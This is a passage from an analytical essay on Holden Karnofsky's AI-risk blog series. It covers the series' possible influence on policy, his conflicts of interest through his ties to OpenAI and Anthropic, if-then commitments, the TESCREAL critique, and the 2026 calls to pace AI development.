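The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from a later report, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND and had once sat on Horizon's advisory board, told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action by the White House. The claim is specific, though a think tank's president has reason to emphasise its successes. That month the United States was expanding its controls on sales of AI chips to China, a policy closer to Karnofsky's "competition" frame than to his "caution" frame.

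None of this shows that the series influenced Washington. Zwetsloot traces the idea for the fellowship to 2019, when he was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and found that technical experts had few ways into policy. Open Philanthropy was also the think tank's main funder. It already believed AI would matter enormously, and would probably have paid for fellows even if Karnofsky had never started a blog.

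### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic

Karnofsky's closest links were with the AI companies. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million, and left in 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had been roommates, and that Karnofsky and Amodei's sister Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement and the shared house when it announced the grant. Karnofsky and Daniela married in August 2017. Both siblings left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it was neglecting safety research in favour of products, and founded Anthropic.

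Some of the ideas Karnofsky explained to the public came from people building advanced AI, so the series was not an outside argument that slowly won over the industry. He traces much of his thinking to Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI while Cotra was writing her report.

In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, Karnofsky also thanks "my wife Daniela Amodei" for reading the earliest drafts, but he does not mention Anthropic. A lay reader in 2021 could not learn from this that she had just co-founded a company that was trying to build the technology the series described. Karnofsky should have told readers, as he did in his February 2023 advice to AI companies.

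The omission matters less for his forecasts than for his advice. He published his 10% estimate in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so his wife's equity in the company cannot explain it. But when he asked in the series whether people should support AI labs with wise leaders, readers would have wanted to know that he was married to the leader of one. He did warn that people overrate this kind of help. The *About (+highlights)* page on Cold Takes still lists him as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a post he has left, with no mention of Anthropic.

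Karnofsky gave up his job as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2023 to concentrate on AI, and joined Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, in 2024. His main work there was *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to stop ordinary users from getting that help.

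This was a considerable change from the series. Policymakers can adopt an if-then rule without believing anything about digital people, the galaxy or the year 2060, so it is much easier for them to accept than Karnofsky's view of history. People who expect the dangerous ability in three years can agree on the same rule as people who expect it in thirty, and if the ability never appears, the rule requires little beyond the testing.

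Carnegie gave the idea a respectable platform, but the industry already knew of it. Anthropic had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which works in this way, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Karnofsky was recommending to governments a kind of rule that Anthropic, his wife's company, already used. He had already disclosed the connection, and it doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it is a reason to look for supporters of the idea who have nothing to gain from it.

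Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the appointment, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in Fortune a month later, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. They wrote that he was a member of the technical staff under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on planning for highly advanced AI. They noted that he was the third member of his close family in an influential role at the company, which investors then valued at $60 billion.

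Few people had thought longer about the policy's subject, so the appointment is easy to defend on merit. The conflict of interest is still serious, because Karnofsky helps write the policy that is supposed to determine when Anthropic holds back a profitable model, and his family owns part of the company. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he did not think it would help much if Anthropic slowed down alone. He may be right, because competitors could carry on. But a promise to delay a model is hard to rely on if the company thinks delaying alone is futile, so this kind of policy depends heavily on governments applying it to everyone.

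### The charge of ideology

Another group of critics objects to the tradition behind the series rather than to its numbers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the project of improving humans through technology), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the movements' ideal of a superior future descends from twentieth-century eugenics. They think talk of "safe" AI for all humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harms to people alive today, especially marginalised people.

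Gebru and Torres are writing about a whole movement, but their description fits much of the series. Digital people, a civilisation that fills the galaxy and a future that dwarfs the present have a long history in transhumanist writing. Karnofsky writes that he understands that earlier futurists and transhumanists influenced the people he learned from, though he has not read much of their work.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2023. Writing for a transhumanist institute, they compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it lumps together movements whose beliefs contradict one another. The series partly supports their objection. Karnofsky says the galactic future might be terrible, asks people not to rush into it, and told Klein that he would go slowly if he could. He therefore disagrees with people who want to build superintelligence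 as fast as possible about the most important practical question, which is how fast to proceed.

The history of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true. If AI automates scientific research by 2040, Karnofsky's forecast will have been right whatever the early transhumanists believed. But the criticism is relevant to what he chose to emphasise. He measured this century's importance by its effect on the galaxy over billions of years, a standard that doesn't follow from the evidence about AI. People who reject that standard can accept his forecasts and still put present harms first.

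Gebru and Torres also argue, more persuasively, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, whereas engineers can test one built for a defined task. The same objection applies to PASTA, since "all the human work needed to speed up science" is not a specification. If-then commitments are a partial answer because they rely on tests for particular dangerous abilities, but they cannot protect against abilities that nobody thought to test for.

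### What had changed by 2026

Karnofsky complained that the possibilities he described got very little attention. In 2021 he compared humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway who discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable and argue about whose fault the noise is, while nobody asks where they are going.

That complaint is now out of date. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's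 *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the September call, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. The proposals are some evidence against the fear, raised by critics in 2023, that attention to long-term risks would spare the companies from binding rules, although Sacks complains that such rules would suit the biggest companies well.

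The public is also worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data (November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Karnofsky's pessimism about slowing AI down now looks overstated. In 2021 he told Klein that restraint was hardly an option. Five years later, the leaders of the main AI companies were asking for some restraint, though they may not get it.

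Developments other than the series may explain this, although the letter's subject, AI that automates the development of AI, is close to the feedback loop Karnofsky described. AI itself changed more than the arguments about it did. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the last post, and people who had never heard of Karnofsky could then judge the technology for themselves. Other warnings also reached far more people than his blog did. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the British companion paper cites that statement.

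Amodei's appeal is especially weak evidence that the series was influential, because he had been discussing these questions with Karnofsky since at least 2016. If the two now sound alike, most likely Karnofsky learned from Amodei, they developed the ideas together, or both were watching the same technology.

The series may well have persuaded some of the letter's 1,100 signatories, or some of the staff who drafted the bills, to start working on AI. A few hundred readers in the right jobs could matter more than millions of podcast listeners. Researchers could find out by asking the signatories and staff what first convinced them, and whether they would have reached the same view without the series.
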